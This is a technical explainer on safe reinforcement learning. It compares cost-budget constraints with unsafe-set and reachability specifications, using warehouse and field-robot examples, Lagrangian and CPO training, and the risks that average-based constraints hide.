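# Violation costs and unsafe-set specifications in reinforcement learning: what each trains an agent to avoid

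## Two ways to state what an agent must avoid

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. A warehouse robot rewarded only for fast deliveries has no reason to avoid forklifts. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second requirement, which the agent must meet regardless of how much reward it could earn by violating it.

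Designers usually state what an agent must avoid in one of two ways. They assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and cap the expected total, or they mark certain states as unsafe and limit the probability of ever entering them. The literature sometimes switches from one to the other. For example, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety, one of which counts agents as safe if "they never reach unsafe states". Its mathematical formulation then caps the expected total cost, and a policy can satisfy that cap while reaching unsafe states fairly often.

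### The model underneath both

A robot carries boxes from a loading dock to a packing station, across a forklift lane two metres wide. At each one-second step, the robot is in some state (its position and speed, say) and picks an action, such as steering or braking. The floor is wet and the wheels sometimes slip, so the same action from the same state can lead to different next states, each with its own transition probability. The robot earns a reward for each box it delivers. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action, so if the position of an approaching forklift affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

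A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the standard definitions, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the agent may randomise. Each run of the policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. The horizon T is the number of steps over which the designer judges the run, and it may be infinite. A run of fixed length is called an episode.

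The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37% as much as one at the first step, and a reward at step 500 for less than 1%. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, mentions a more physical interpretation, in which γ is the probability that the episode continues for another step. At γ = 0.99, episodes then last 100 steps on average. Discounting is mostly a convenience for rewards, but applying it to harm treats a later collision as less important than one now, a judgement designers do not always make deliberately.

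### A budget on total cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c, a non-negative number charged at each step and kept apart from the reward, and a budget d. The agent's task is then

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost is at most d. E is the average over all trajectories that the policy and the slippery floor can produce.

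Papers differ in how they total and limit costs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give costs their own discount factor, the γ_c above. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but sums the cost without discounting over a finite horizon. Gu's review allows several cost functions, each with its own budget. A budget of 10 can therefore mean quite different things in two papers, even if their costs measure the same thing.

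This form suits harms that accumulate. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez use the example of an electric car whose energy consumption must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. No single kilometre is forbidden, because the driver is stranded only if the total consumption is too high.

An expected-cost budget suits other harms less well, because it caps an average over runs. *From Cumulative Constraints* points out that a policy can meet the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) raises the same problem for whole trajectories, since the average also covers starting states and low costs from many easy starts can offset high costs from a bad one. Budgets used in practice are also often well above zero. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated test tasks, is built around expected-cost budgets, and *Stochastic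 Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates methods there against a native cost limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1 and nothing is discounted, that limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per run.

### A limit on entering an unsafe set

A reachability specification starts from an unsafe set U, the states the agent must not enter. For the robot, U is every state in which it stands in the forklift lane. The hard form requires that no trajectory the policy can produce enters U. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a condition on every state the policy reaches with nonzero probability, so on a wet floor even a very unlikely slip into the lane violates it.

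The probabilistic form gives some ground:

$$\Pr_\pi\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big)\le\delta.$$

The left side is the violation probability, the chance that a run enters the unsafe set at least once within the horizon. With δ = 0.01, the robot may enter the lane in at most one run in a hundred. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) examines which starting states allow some policy to keep this probability within a given tolerance. For the hard form, the corresponding states make up the feasible set, and finding them is a large part of training.

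The horizon affects a violation probability more than it affects a discounted cost. Suppose the robot runs without end and has a 0.1% chance of being in the lane at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one violation is about 63% over 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% over 10,000. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected total discounted cost of the endless run is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. A budget of 0.1 would therefore allow this policy, even though the robot is almost certain to enter the lane.

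### Three scores for the same run

Violation-cost and unsafe-set specifications differ in how they turn a trajectory into a number. Sorting papers by whether they name an unsafe set works badly, because a cost function can specify the set just as well.

Each state has a safety margin h, its signed distance to the unsafe set, which is positive outside the lane and negative inside it. In the first of three example runs, the warehouse robot drives 10 centimetres inside the edge of the lane for six seconds. In the second, it drives straight across at 1.5 metres per second, with margins of 2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 metres. In the third, it takes a detour and stays at least 20 centimetres from the lane.

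| Run | Unsafe steps (sum) | Entered the lane? | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the edge | 6 | yes | −0.1 m |
| Cuts across | 1 | yes | −1.0 m |
| Detours | 0 | no | 0.2 m |

Counting unsafe steps makes skimming the edge of the lane six times as bad as cutting straight across. Scoring only whether the robot entered makes them equally bad, and scoring by the lowest margin makes the straight crossing far worse. If forklifts come through rarely and at random, the risk grows with time spent in the lane, so the count is probably the right score. If the lane were the edge of a loading pit, how far the robot went in would matter more, and six seconds on the rim would be little worse than one.

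The count also depends on the length of the time step, which has nothing to do with safety. Halving the step to half a second gives the skimming run about twelve unsafe steps instead of six, even though the robot moves exactly as before. The yes-or-no score does not change, and in this example neither does the lowest margin. The same violation budget is therefore stricter for a controller that uses a shorter time step.

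Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the first two scores side by side for one hazard set. In the notation used here, the expected number of unsafe steps is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big],$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. The violation probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\prod_{j<t}\mathbf{1}\{s_j\notin U\}\Big)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big].$$

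The two lines differ only in the product in round brackets. It equals 1 as long as the robot has stayed out of the lane and stays at 0 after the robot first enters, so only the first entry counts. Both lines are expectations and use the same U.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write a safety constraint as a requirement that the expected value of some function of the whole trajectory be at most zero. If that function is the discounted sum of costs, with the budget folded into the cost, the result is a constrained MDP. If it is 1 − δ minus an indicator that equals 1 when every state on the trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the probability of a violation to δ. They add that, with a suitable choice of cost, satisfying the cost constraint can guarantee the probabilistic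 one, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

An undiscounted budget on expected unsafe steps cannot distinguish between policies that have the same expected count but different probabilities of violation. Suppose one policy skims the edge of the unsafe set for six steps in one run out of a hundred, while another cuts across it in a single step in six runs out of a hundred. Both detour around it in all other runs. Each policy averages 0.06 unsafe steps per run, but the violation probability is 1% for the first and 6% for the second.

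Charging 1 for each step in an unsafe set is still a cost specification, though its name often suggests otherwise. Wachi and colleagues describe the "state constraint" as a way to keep an agent from visiting unsafe states, and they note its wide use in robotics. Their formula for it caps the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, and they point out that it becomes an ordinary cost constraint when the cost is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Most people would expect the name to mean a limit on the chance of ever visiting the set, which their survey lists separately as the "joint chance constraint", one of the seven published forms it compares. Readers can tell which requirement a paper uses by checking whether its formula counts unsafe steps after the first.

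A cost that uses the margin is not necessarily a reachability specification either. *Safe Score Matching* describes a cost equal to the depth of the violation at each step, and zero when there is none. The skimming run then has a total cost of 0.6 and the crossing 1.0, so the total now reflects depth. But the cost is still a sum, so eleven seconds of skimming would score worse than the crossing. The lowest margin, by contrast, depends only on the worst moment of the run. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue for scoring by the peak because one severe violation can be catastrophic even when the cumulative cost is small.

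The lowest margin also gives more information than the yes-or-no score. Its sign shows whether the robot entered the lane, and its size shows how deep it went, or how close it came if it stayed out. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the point about closeness for the equivalent worst-case function. When outcomes are random, averaging the lowest margin can hide violations. A policy with a lowest margin of 2 metres in nine runs out of ten and −1 metre in the tenth averages 1.7 metres, but it enters the lane in 10% of runs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the hard requirement with a condition on an expected, discounted peak cost, and they claim equivalence only for the deterministic case.

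The sign of the margin is easy to misread because papers define it differently. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, puts failure below zero, the convention used here. *Safe Score Matching* and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) put violations above zero, so the deepest intrusion is a maximum instead of a minimum. The function in the Hamilton-Jacobi paper also never goes below zero, so it gives the same value to a state that barely avoids a violation as to one that is far from it.

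### Where the two traditions come from

The budget comes from operations research and the control of queues and networks. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), which later papers cite for the framework, treats a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few losses and high throughput, who minimises one cost subject to caps on the others. An average is a sensible target for these quantities because a network can tolerate some delayed packets. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) had already proved that with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than one that never randomises, provided that some policy meets the constraints. With a single budget, the best warehouse policy may therefore have to randomise at one spot on the floor, crossing the forklift lane on some runs and going round it on others, with the odds set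 so that the average cost just fits the budget. Randomising is harmless in a routing problem, but it seems odder when one of the options is to cross a forklift lane.

Reachability comes from control theory. Abate, Prandini and colleagues describe the basic question as whether a system's state will reach a certain set within some time horizon, from given starting conditions and possibly under a control input. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) computes reachable sets by solving a partial differential equation and treats uncertainty as an opponent's move. The margin-based methods developed from this line of work. The violation probability has a different precursor, *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate and colleagues, 2008), which uses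 dynamic programming to find "maximally safe" policies over a finite horizon and tries the method on temperature regulation.

The cost budget was easier to adopt in reinforcement learning than the unsafe set, because a discounted sum of costs has the same structure as a discounted sum of rewards, so existing algorithms could estimate it. Adoption still took time. Chow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that constrained MDPs had not been very popular in the field, because the classical linear programming solution assumed a known model with finitely many states. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues listed the expected-cost form among the most popular formulations.

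A minimum over time fitted reinforcement learning less well. The classical methods for computing it had been practical only for systems with up to six state dimensions, according to Ganai and colleagues, and its natural step-by-step update lacks the contraction property, which guarantees that repeated updates converge on a single answer. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) restored that property by adding a discount factor in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and Fisac and colleagues extended the idea to model-free learning in 2019, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These methods sought safe behaviour without considering the task reward. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which claims to be the first to bring reachability constraints into constrained reinforcement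 learning, maximised reward subject to the agent staying out of the unsafe set permanently.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that earlier reachability methods mostly use hard constraints and do not extend easily to cumulative budgets. Researchers were also late to account for randomness. Of the three model-free safe-learning methods that Ganai and colleagues tabulate, two assume a deterministic environment.

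## Deciding what should count as a violation

A field robot works beside a patch of soft ground in episodes of 100 steps. Its designer marks the patch as unsafe and is choosing among three trained policies. Policy A earns an average reward of 10. It stays off the patch in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% the robot gets stuck at the start and spends all 100 steps in the patch, 3 metres from the edge. Policy B earns 9 and enters the patch for one step in half of its episodes, going 0.2 metres in. Policy C takes a long detour, earns 6 and never enters the patch.

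| Policy | Average reward | Expected unsafe steps | Violation probability | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 3 m |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 m |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | none |

For the same unsafe set and the same policies A, B and C, the best allowed policy depends on the constraint. A limit of 0.6 expected unsafe steps rules out A, and B is then the best choice because it earns more than C. A limit of 0.05 on the probability of a violation rules out B, and A is then the best choice. A ban on entering the patch leaves only C.

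The budget leads to an odder choice if the robot may pick a policy at random before each episode. Suppose it runs A in a share p of episodes and B in the rest. The expected number of unsafe steps is then

$$p\times 1.0+(1-p)\times 0.5=0.5+0.5p,$$

which reaches 0.6 at p = 0.2. Running A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2, and no other mixture of the three policies earns more within the budget. The violation probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.40.

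Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, show the same effect with a limit on the chance of failure. One path has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and another has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. With a limit of 1%, a driver who must commit to one path has to take the one with a cost of 20. A driver who chooses by flipping a fair coin at the start has an average cost of 15 and fails exactly 1% of the time. They also prove that with a single limit, mixing two policies is always enough.

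In the field robot's case, loosening the budget can reduce the share of episodes with a violation. At a budget of 0.5, the best choice is B alone, which enters the patch in 50% of episodes. At 0.6, the best choice is the mixture of A and B, which enters it in about 40%, and at 1.0 it is A alone, which enters it in 1%. Tightening the budget from 1.0 to 0.5 would therefore make episodes with a violation fifty times as common. Under a ban, randomising gains nothing, because a mixture stays off the patch in every episode only if each policy in it does.

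### Questions for the designer

The right choice among the three policies depends on what the soft ground does to the robot. To choose, a designer can ask whether a second violation is as bad as the first, whether a violation's duration and depth matter, whether the agent can recover, whether any policy can avoid violations entirely, and whether the agent must be safe during training or only afterwards.

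With battery wear, a second violation is about as bad as the first. Each deep discharge shortens the battery's life a little, and the agent uses the same battery in every episode, so one hard day can offset several gentle ones. A summed cost with a budget on its expected value fits this harm well. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise consider a whole-episode budget suitable for energy consumption and the overuse of resources, but consider a limit at every step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

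Running out of charge on the road is a different matter, even though the cost is again energy. Suppose an electric car has a 40 kWh battery and its policy uses 30 kWh on half of its trips and 46 kWh on the other half. The average is 38 kWh, which is within the budget, and half of the drivers end up stranded. Charge saved on one trip does nothing for a driver on another, so the cap has to apply to each trip. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study a requirement of this kind that tolerates some failures:

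$$\Pr_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The total cost of an episode must stay within d in all but a fraction δ of episodes. For the field robot, with costs undiscounted over 100 steps, setting d to 5 unsafe steps and δ to 0.005 would rule out A, which exceeds that limit in 1% of episodes, and accept B, which never has more than one unsafe step.

A serious collision usually ends the run, so there is no second violation to count. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, model such harms as "error states" in which control stops, and define risk as the probability of ever reaching one. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They object to treating the explosion as a large negative reward, because the designer then does not know how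 likely it remains. They also think it inappropriate to combine the explosion and the plant's yield in one measure when lives are at stake. For harms like these, a limit on the probability of a violation is suitable, or a ban if some policy can satisfy it.

Ending an episode at the first violation can change which policy is best. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that if the designer assigns a cost of 1 on entry to an unsafe state and then ends the episode, the expected cost equals the violation probability. Policy A's expected cost then falls from 1.0 to 0.01, while B's stays at 0.5. Assuming the rewards do not change, the best policy within the budget of 0.6 changes from B to A.

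When an agent speeds, both how long it speeds and how far it exceeds the limit matter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test tasks, a four-legged robot runs along an avenue and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds the speed limit. The cost is a yes-or-no signal, so it is the same whether the robot goes slightly or far too fast. Suppose one car drives 30 km/h over the limit for ten seconds and another drives 3 km/h over for a minute. With one-second steps, the yes-or-no cost is 10 for the first car and 60 for the second. If the cost is the excess speed instead, the totals are 300 and 180, so the first car gets the larger penalty, which is probably what most people would want.

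Summing depth also widens the gap between A and B. A's expected summed depth is 0.01 × 100 × 3 = 3.0, and B's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A is thirty times worse by this score but only twice as bad by the count of unsafe steps. If only the worst moment matters, as with a robot that can't be recovered once it sinks more than half a metre, a limit on depth in every episode is simpler, and only B meets it.

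The number of unsafe steps is meaningful only if the agent can recover. If the robot cannot free itself from the mud, A's 100 unsafe steps mostly reflect where the designer ended the episode. In episodes of 1,000 steps, A's expected count would be 10, but the harm would be the same and the violation probability would still be 1%. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. If the glass falls and breaks, counting the steps it stays broken adds nothing useful.

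A violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Zhang and colleagues point out that an action can have long-term effects that a single later step cannot undo. For example, a racing car that needs 20 steps to slow down cannot do so in time if it is 10 steps from an obstacle, although it has hit nothing yet. A limit on the immediate cost would miss this danger, so they limit the expected future cost from every state the agent visits. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the limit for the current step is 0.1 but every available action has a cost of 0.5, so the agent cannot avoid a violation.

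The designer also has to define the set to suit the task, because a posture that counts as a fall in one task may be required in another. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. They required its base to stay at least 0.67 metres high for walking and 0.4 metres for squatting. For crawling, they required the base and head to stay below a ceiling, which they lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

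A ban is useful only if some policy can meet it. Policy C does, but it earns 4 points less reward than A. Geibel and Wysotzki think that agents generally cannot avoid error states completely, so their method takes a tolerated risk as an input. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) similarly says that in practice, under uncertainty and disturbances, strict constraints may be impossible to meet or may make the controller far too cautious. Many designs therefore use soft constraints, which permit temporary violations but penalize them. If gusts of wind could push the field robot onto the patch from anywhere nearby, even C might violate a ban, and the designer would have to specify a tolerable probability of violation.

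Setting an expected-cost budget close to zero is a poor substitute for a ban. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained this way often either stop improving at the task or still end up with a cost above zero. An agent can easily exceed the budget when an episode has thousands of steps, and the total cost gives little indication of which action caused the problem.

Designers choose when safety has to hold separately from how to score it. If training takes place in a simulator, violations there harm nobody, so the designer can judge only the finished policy. The survey by Wachi and colleagues notes that training on a fixed set of recorded data is also safe, because the agent does not act in the real environment. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues use the example of a rover that learns on Mars to argue against requiring safety only "on average", since a single violation may end the mission.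 Their method estimates the cost of each action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and lets the agent choose only among actions that still fall below the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent triggers an emergency stop and returns to its starting state. The guarantee therefore depends on a stop that works from every state, which is easier to provide in a laboratory than on Mars.

According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that guarantee safety throughout training are usually more cautious because they explore fewer states. The phrase "safe during training" also doesn't specify how violations are counted. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean that every policy the agent executes keeps its *expected* cost within the budget, and states that individual runs may exceed the budget. By that definition, with a budget of 1.0, policy A is safe even in an episode it spends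 entirely in the mud. A limit of 0.05 on the probability of a violation in each episode still allows about 500 episodes with violations in a training run of 10,000.

### Seven published forms

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven ways that papers write a safety constraint. The last three must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

| Form | What is averaged over episodes | What must hold in every episode | What it ignores |
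|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected cumulative cost | Discounted total cost | Nothing | Whether a few episodes carry most of the cost |
| 2. State constraint | Discounted number of steps in the unsafe set | Nothing | The same, and depth |
| 3. Joint chance constraint | Whether the run ever enters the unsafe set (1 or 0) | Nothing | Everything after the first entry, and depth |
| 4. Expected cost at each step | Cost at each time step, taken separately | Nothing | Whether costs at different steps fall in the same episode |
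| 5. Almost-sure cumulative cost | Nothing | Discounted total cost stays within the budget | How the total is spread over the steps, apart from discounting |
| 6. Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | Nothing | Cost at every step stays within one limit | How long the cost stays just under the limit |
| 7. Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | Nothing | Cost at every step stays within that step's limit | The same, unless the limit depends on past costs |

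The survey groups the first four forms as constraints on average safety. The joint chance constraint belongs in this group even though it is written as a probability, because a probability is the average of a yes-or-no score. The survey also proves that some of these forms can reproduce others.

The fourth and seventh forms are easy to confuse, since both set a limit ξ for every step t:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)]\le \xi_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi_t\big)=1.$$

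With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit of 0.02 at every step, policy A satisfies the left-hand requirement because it has a 1% chance of being in the mud at each step, even though the same 1% of episodes are in the mud every time. B passes only if its clips are spread out in time, and fails if they all happen at step 40, where its expected cost is then 0.5. Only C satisfies the right-hand requirement. A changing limit is useful for speeding because the legal speed changes along the road. The fifth form, with no discounting and a cap of 5 unsafe steps, selects B.

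Papers sometimes use these names inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues define a state-wise constraint as a hard limit at every step, which corresponds to the almost-sure forms. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) starts from the same idea but aims to satisfy the constraint "in expectation". The survey lists its algorithm under the fourth form.

Some requirements fall outside the seven in the table. The survey mentions limits on the variance of the return, which suit finance, and a requirement that the agent can always get back to its safe starting state, which addresses recovery directly. Other researchers write the constraint in a formal logic or in ordinary language. Lu and Yi's limit on the chance that a run's total cost is too high is also missing from the table, but it may be the best fit for a battery that must last the trip.

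Wachi and colleagues observe that the almost-sure forms usually give more safety and less reward. They also observe that the algorithms in widely used open-source toolkits mostly implement the first and fifth forms. A designer who needs another form may have to train on a substitute. Mestres and colleagues found that directly limiting the violation probability tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they trained their robots on a cumulative cost instead. They still reported the share of episodes with at least one violation.

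## Training with a violation cost and a budget

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number. To make an agent respect a cost budget, a designer has to work the cost into that number, and the usual way is to charge the agent for each unit of cost and let training find the right price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

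where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost of the policy π, and d is the budget. When the cost is over budget, a higher λ makes the expression smaller, so the minimisation raises the price. When the cost is under budget, the minimisation lowers the price, though never below zero.

### How the price adjusts

Each round of training starts with a batch of episodes under the current policy, from which the agent estimates its expected total cost. It also estimates two "advantages" for each action it took. The reward advantage A_R is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same for cost. The agent then changes its policy to favour actions with a high value of A_R − λA_C. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this takes only small changes to the code of standard algorithms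 such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is why "PPO-Lagrangian" is such a common baseline. Finally, the price moves in proportion to the overspend:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment.

In the field robot example from the previous section, policy A earns 10 and averages 1.0 unsafe steps per episode, B earns 9 and averages 0.5, and C earns 6 and never enters the soft ground. The budget is 0.6, η is 3 and the penalty per unsafe step starts at zero. For simplicity, the example assumes that each round finds the best of the three policies at the current penalty, although a real neural network would move only part of the way there.

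| Round | λ | A: 10 − λ | B: 9 − 0.5λ | C | Best | Cost minus budget | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | A | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 6.0 | A | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 | B | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.95 | 6.0 | B | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.0 | A | +0.4 | 3.0 |

The multiplier starts at 3.0 and falls to 1.8 over four rounds in which the robot uses B. The robot then uses A for one round, which raises the multiplier back to 3.0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost over each cycle is (4 × 0.5 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.6, exactly the budget, and the robot uses A in 20% of rounds and B in 80%, as in the best mixture. But a designer deploys one policy, usually the last, so if training stops on a round with A, the deployed policy's cost is 67% over budget.

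Real training also oscillates, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a serious issue with the method. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel address this with a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which makes the penalty weight also respond to how far the cost currently exceeds the budget and how fast that excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation.

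Fixing the weight on the violation cost in advance would stop the oscillation, but the right weight is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed weights on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs outside a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

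A fixed penalty works better if it applies only to cost above the limit. Zhang and colleagues use a constant penalty of 5 per unit of excess cost, and they prove that such a penalty gives the same solution as the adjustable multiplier if it is at least as large as the largest multiplier needed. For the field robot, the threshold is 2, the penalty per unit of cost at which A and B are equally good. Any penalty above 2 per unit of cost over 0.6 makes the 20–80 mixture the best choice.

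### Trust regions

At each update, Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the budget. It does this without keeping a running penalty weight on the cost. The policies close enough to the current one form the "trust region". The search is limited to this region because the predictions come from episodes of the current policy and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. If no policy in the region appears to meet the budget, the update just reduces the cost.

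The method comes with a worst-case guarantee for every update, not only for the end of training:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here κ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because with γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so with a budget of 25, the bound is higher than any possible total once ε is above about 0.05. The bound also doesn't account for errors in the estimates.

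The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with an adjustable multiplier, using the same trust-region updates for both. CPO kept costs close to the limit, while the multiplier often over- or under-corrected. In the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the multiplier stayed roughly within budget until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier. In two simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at a very high value of 1,000 prevented budget violations but could cut the reward substantially.

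They also added a safety factor that resembles an unsafe-set specification. The cost became 1 for each step in an unsafe state plus the predicted probability of entering one within a fixed time. This gave earlier warning than the original cost and almost made up for CPO's approximation errors. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) later changed the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones, where "safe" still means that the expected cost is within the budget.

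### What the agent learns from a budget

Both methods train the agent to weigh violations against reward, rather than to treat them as forbidden. With a penalty of 2.4 per step on the soft ground, the field robot should take one more step there whenever that step brings more than 2.4 in extra reward.

An agent that stays under budget gives up reward if a riskier policy would earn more. In the worked example, B has a violation cost of 0.5 against a budget of 0.6, and the unused 0.1 lowers the penalty weight until the agent prefers A again. With a budget of 1.0, A meets the budget exactly in the first round, so the weight stays at zero and the robot is not penalized for A's 100 steps in the mud.

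CPO also tends to use the whole budget. Achiam and colleagues report that the cost settled almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks. They count this as a success, which it is for the problem as stated. But a designer who sets a budget of 25 as a ceiling that the agent will rarely approach should expect an average close to 25.

### Where the average misleads

An agent can meet the budget even if it commits a violation in every episode. A robot that touches a hazard for 20 steps in every episode stays within the benchmark budget of 25.

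The pattern of those 20 steps doesn't matter either. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two trajectories with similar total costs, one with up to 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most 3. They consider the longer stretch more harmful and less useful for learning, because the agent discovers little about where the unsafe region begins.

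Harmless episodes can also offset disastrous ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. It moves the multiplier exactly as much as a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

They then tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, the mean cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies are poor evidence against constraining the average cost, because their average costs also exceeded the budget. On the easiest task, three of the algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget, so the more basic problem was that training had not enforced the constraint.

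The clearest example is CPO, whose mean cost on that task was 19, within the budget, but whose worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes contribute 0.1 × 139 = 13.9 to the mean, or 73% of the total cost, and the other nine-tenths average only 5.7. CPO also earned a reward of only about 3, compared with 25 for the three algorithms that exceeded the budget.

Rare accidents pose a different problem because they add little to the expected cost and are hard to estimate from samples. Suppose an accident costs 1,000 and happens in one episode out of 10,000. Its true expected cost is 0.1, or 0.4% of a budget of 25. Training usually has to estimate this cost from batches of episodes. A batch of 100 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no accident, which makes the estimate zero, while a single accident raises it to 10, a hundred times the true value. If training lasts 5,000 episodes,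 there is a 61% chance that the accident never happens and so never affects the penalty weight.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how this problem grows as the event gets rarer. When an agent estimates the probability p of a rare event from N episodes, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is about 1/(pN). For the accident above and a batch of 100 episodes, this ratio is 100, so the typical error is ten times the true probability. Reducing the error to 10% would take a million episodes. Limiting the violation probability directly does not avoid this problem, because the agent still has to estimate the same small probability.

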